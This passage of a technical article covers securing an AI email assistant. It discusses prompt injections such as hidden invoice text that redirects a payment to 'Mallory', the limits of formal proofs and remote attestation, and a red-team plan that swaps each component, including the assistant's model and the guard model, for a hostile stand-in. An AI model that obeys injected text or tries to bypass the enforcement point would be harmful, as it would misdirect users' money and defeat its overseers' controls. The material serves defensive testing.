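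The definition also allows some serious leaks. Suppose an agent tells outsiders whether a guess at a secret number is right. For any two numbers, some guess would distinguish them, so the agent still counts as secure when an injection makes it send the whole number. Dongol offers a stricter version that rejects this case. A monitor that denies everything also counts as secure, so designers have to measure usefulness separately.

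*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends the comparison from what an agent reveals to what it does. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, and hidden text in the invoice tells it to pay Mallory as well. An agent that makes both payments fails, because no invoice could make the reference agent pay twice. If the hidden text only changes the payee to Mallory, an agent that pays her passes, because an invoice that openly named Mallory would have had the same effect. That payment is another case of harmful content in a permitted action, which the company leaves to the guard model and the employee.

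### What no proof covers

People use "formally verified" to mean many different things, as Keles complains, so a buyer has to ask which property the proof establishes and what it assumes. Even a perfect proof of the policy engine in the company's framework would leave out at least four things.

Proving the engine correct does not fix a wrong policy. If rule 1 treats a mailing list as a colleague and the list includes a contractor, the proved engine sends the contractor confidential files every time.

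Dongol's theorems assume that the agent reaches every tool and every untrusted source through the monitor. They don't apply to an agent with an unchecked web browser.

A proof about compiled code relies on a description of the processor. In 2018, researchers showed with the Spectre and Meltdown attacks that real processors could leak memory in ways such descriptions left out.

A bug in the proof checker could let a false proof through. Kleppmann considers this close to impossible because the checker is small and itself verified, and the company can also run a finished proof through a second checker written by other people. Bugs are more likely in the code that a proved program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a test that ran a proved program 105 million times. The test found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found two bugs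 outside the part that the proofs covered, including one in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need.

### Remote attestation

A proof about one version of the enforcement point doesn't help if the server is running another. *Remote attestation* gives a remote computer evidence of which code the server is running. As a protected program loads, the server's hardware hashes it. The remote computer sends a random number, and the hardware returns the hash and that number, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer put in the chip. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old answer. The remote computer then checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.

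The company's key holder could require this before it issues a mail token. If someone altered the enforcement point on disk, its hash would change and it would get no tokens. The hash should also cover the rules, or an attacker could run the genuine program with a policy that allows everything.

Attestation doesn't show that the code is free of faults, since a faulty program still produces the expected hash. Linking the hash to source code that someone has read requires build provenance or a reproducible build. The hash also describes the program only as it was when it loaded, so it doesn't change if an attacker later takes control through a memory error. The company also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because anyone who obtains the signing key can forge the evidence.

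Even unaltered code can go wrong if it relies on the machine around it. In his work on integrity, Dongol analyses several cases involving enclaves, the protected areas that attestation usually covers. A sample program for Intel's enclaves accepted a memory address from the untrusted machine, which could then choose the key that encrypted the user's data. A one-time password generator stored its counter outside the enclave, so an attacker could restore an old copy and make it repeat a password. The company's key holder would have the same weakness if it kept its hourly count of tokens on a disk that an intruder could rewrite.

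In a third case, the machine simulated a confidential payment on the Secret Network blockchain without completing it. The outcome showed whether the sender could afford the payment. Attestation would not have detected a problem in any of the three cases, because each enclave was running the intended code.

### Making each part hostile

The company can run the hostile-part test as an experiment as well as on paper. It builds a copy of the system with fake keys, a fake mail server and invented confidential files, each containing a unique phrase. Before each run, testers write down the loss they expect. They then replace one part with a hostile stand-in and search everything that leaves the system for the unique phrases and for messages that the rules forbid.

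| Hostile part | What the stand-in does | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's model, its surrounding code and its tools | Proposes forbidden messages and tries to contact the mail server directly | No forbidden mail, but false statements in permitted messages |
| Guard model | Approves everything, then refuses everything | Abusive or fraudulent text gets out, then mail stops |
| Attachment parser | Returns invented text | The assistant is misled, but the mail rules hold |
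| Log | Copies its entries to an outsider and deletes some | Records of who wrote to whom, but no message text |
| Employee's login | Consents to every request | Unlabelled files go to known contacts |
| Taint tracking | Removes every "secret" mark | Confidential text gets out, but labelled files don't |
| Orchestrating code | Gives the policy engine false labels | Confidential files get out |
| Policy engine | Allows everything | Any forbidden mail, up to the hourly limit on tokens |
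| Enforcement point | Ignores the verdict | Any forbidden mail, up to the same limit |
| Key holder | Issues tokens to anyone who asks | Mail in any employee's name, with no limit |
| One administrator's account | Tries to add an outside contact | Nothing without a second administrator |
| Update channel | Delivers an altered policy engine | Nothing, unless the administrators approve its hash |

The company doesn't run this experiment on the operating system, because a hostile kernel can do anything on its machine. The testers also make the assistant, the guard model, the attachment parser and the log hostile at once. None of these is in the TCB for the mail rules, so even together they shouldn't be able to release a forbidden message. A script that issues tool calls can stand in for the assistant's model, so that each run gives the same result.

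A bigger loss than expected means the list of trusted parts is wrong. If the hostile assistant gets a message out without a token, for example, there is a route to the mail server that the kernel doesn't block. The testers also look into any loss smaller than expected, because the stand-in may not have worked. They record how long it takes for someone to notice. The nightly comparison of the log with the mail server's record should reveal deleted entries by the next morning.

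A stand-in does only what its author thought of, so these runs still test only a sample of possible behavior. The company can improve the runs by giving an AI agent full control of one part of the copy and several days to get a marked file out. It can limit its proofs to code with a short specification, such as the policy engine and the key holder.

The company repeats the runs after every change to the code or the configuration. A run of the first design with a guard model that scored every message as routine would have exposed the danger of the consent shortcut at once, because attachments would have reached outsiders without a consent window opening.
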